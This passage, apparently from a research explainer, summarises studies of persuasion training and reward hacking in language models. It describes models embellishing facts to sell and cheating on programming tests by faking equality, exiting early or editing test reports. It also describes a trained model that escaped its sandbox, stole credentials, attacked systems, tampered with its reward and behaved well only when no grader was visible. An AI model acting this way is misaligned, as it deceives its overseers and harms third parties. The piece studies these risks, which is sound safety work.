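| Populism, elections | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| Populism, elections | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
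| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Disinformation, social media | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The harms rose in nine of the ten combinations of harm and model, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, a model raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

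Some of the percentage increases look large because the starting rates were low. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is about three more posts in every hundred. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation after training on choices is about five more pitches out of 1,024, and its sales hardly improved, so this result shows little trade-off between honesty and success. The averages come from three runs of the judge on the same messages, so they don't show how much the results would vary if El and Zou retrained the models. Counting populism as a harm is also debatable.

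Llama's posts on social media became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell by more than a quarter, so Llama didn't need to make more false claims to win over the audience. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by characteristics such as age, education and income, the models again became more persuasive. Misrepresentation and populism rose, but on average disinformation in elections didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

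Some of the persuasiveness carried over to real people, who said the trained Llama model's product descriptions made them more likely to buy than the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). These were stated preferences, not actual purchases.

Models that also learned from the audience's thoughts won slightly more often on average in all three settings than models that learned from choices alone, and were about as harmful overall. The more detailed feedback taught them more about what the audience liked, but it couldn't teach them much about accuracy because the audience couldn't check the facts. El and Zou suggest that real users, who have other sources of information, might punish some fabrications. RLHS found a similar problem in shop assistants that customers rated before learning whether the product was suitable. A sale is a measured consequence, but it happens before the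 ones the customer cares about.

The study measured behaviour and didn't test what goals the models had learned. A model that had learned to pursue sales might produce these numbers, but so might one that had picked up a more forceful style and embellished more often as a result.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved badly in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute, and describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

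The Anthropic team first taught the model about some possible cheats, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on invented articles. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where three cheats worked. A program could return an object that compared as equal to any answer, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report to "passed". Finally, the team tested the model on six evaluations of misconduct. Training on the articles hadn't made the model misbehave more, so the increase in misconduct came with reinforcement learning.

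Golechha and colleagues used four models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the cheats, all four learned to use them under most training settings, even though the prompt also told them not to. When the models instead learned about the cheats from about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

Wider misconduct was less consistent. In the four Olmo runs that learned to cheat from documents, the average rate of misaligned answers was between 6% and 13%. Much of this came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, where the rate ranged from 15% to 65%. Two runs of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed scored 65% and 39% on it. A comparison run in which the cheats didn't work also became slightly more prone to misconduct, so it's less clear how much cheating contributed to the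 7-billion-parameter model's average. Unlike in Anthropic's study, training on the documents alone increased misconduct in two of the models, before any reinforcement learning.

The replication also found a problem with using a model's written reasoning to work out its goal. Some models trained with a KL penalty, which is meant to keep them close to their starting behaviour, learned to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem properly. Models trained without the penalty mentioned the cheat more often and misbehaved more elsewhere.

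A larger experiment gives clearer evidence about goals. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a training run where the company had made little effort to prevent cheating.

In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked a system it had already described as real. Before this training, the model had never launched an unauthorised attack in these tests. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to please the grader or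 score well.

But the model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misconduct. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode. Its misconduct was narrower than that in Anthropic's 2025 study, which appeared in unrelated tests. The model seems to have pursued a high score on its current task.

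This is close to what Turner means by a reward optimiser, since a model that steals an answer key earns the reward without doing the task. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Turner notes that a model may use the word "reward" to refer only to doing well, and Qi and colleagues chose the environments because cheating worked in them. Their simulations copied real incidents from 2026 in which models attacked systems without permission. The researchers tentatively call reward hacking a plausible risk factor for those incidents, but Anthropic's own assessment found no single root cause.

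### How each property of feedback changes the range of goals

No experiment has varied the delay, multidimensionality, stochasticity and opacity of feedback one at a time and measured which goals an agent learned, so we have to infer their effects. A goal fits the training data if an agent that pursued it perfectly would earn close to the highest possible reward. Each of these properties can rule out some of the goals that fit or make new ones fit.

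Delaying the reward can discourage some goals and encourage others. If the company waits three weeks and then counts crashes, an agent that aims to impress a reviewer on the first day will no longer earn high reward, unless impressive patches are also reliable. But the agent has three weeks to influence the count, so aiming to manipulate it may now earn high reward. MONA's short horizons remove much of the reward for such plans. Delay also leaves goals that differ only after scoring ends with the same reward, so an agent that cares about crashes for exactly three weeks earns as much as one that cares about them indefinitely.

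Measuring more outcomes should narrow the range of behaviors that earn a high reward. An agent could reduce crashes by making the program refuse to start, but this would no longer earn a high reward if the company also counted logins. Combining the measurements into a single number loses some of this advantage, because the agent can make up for fewer logins with fewer crashes. Any outcome the company doesn't measure remains unconstrained, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system example.

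Random errors in the score widen the range of goals an agent can end up with, because they weaken the few updates that favor one goal over another. Suppose two goals lead to different results on 1% of training tasks, and the verifier passes correct attempts only 60 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Pursuing the wrong goal then lowers the average training reward by at most 0.006, instead of 0.01 with an error-free verifier. If training stops within 0.006 of the optimum, the agent can end up with either goal.

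Randomness in the environment can have the opposite effect. A power failure might disable the crash counter while users keep reporting problems, much as a random maze sometimes puts the cheese away from the corner. Such accidents help the agent learn the intended goal if they happen often enough and the company can still score the agent's behavior correctly when they do.

The range of goals that training could produce widens most directly when the scorer can't see part of what happens. Two goals that differ only in what the scorer can't see will earn identical rewards however long training lasts, so gaps in a verifier can do more harm than noise. Hiding the scoring from the agent may help, since an agent that never encounters the reward button can't learn to press it. Turner recommends keeping the button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do. Scoring is harder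 to hide from language models, which have already read about tests and graders.

Hiding the grader during an evaluation could also mislead the company. The model that Qi and colleagues trained looked aligned when it had no grader, so testing it only under that condition would have missed the problem. The company should therefore also test its agent with a visible scoring program that is easy to cheat, and use a separate crash count to check whether the agent still fixes the bugs.
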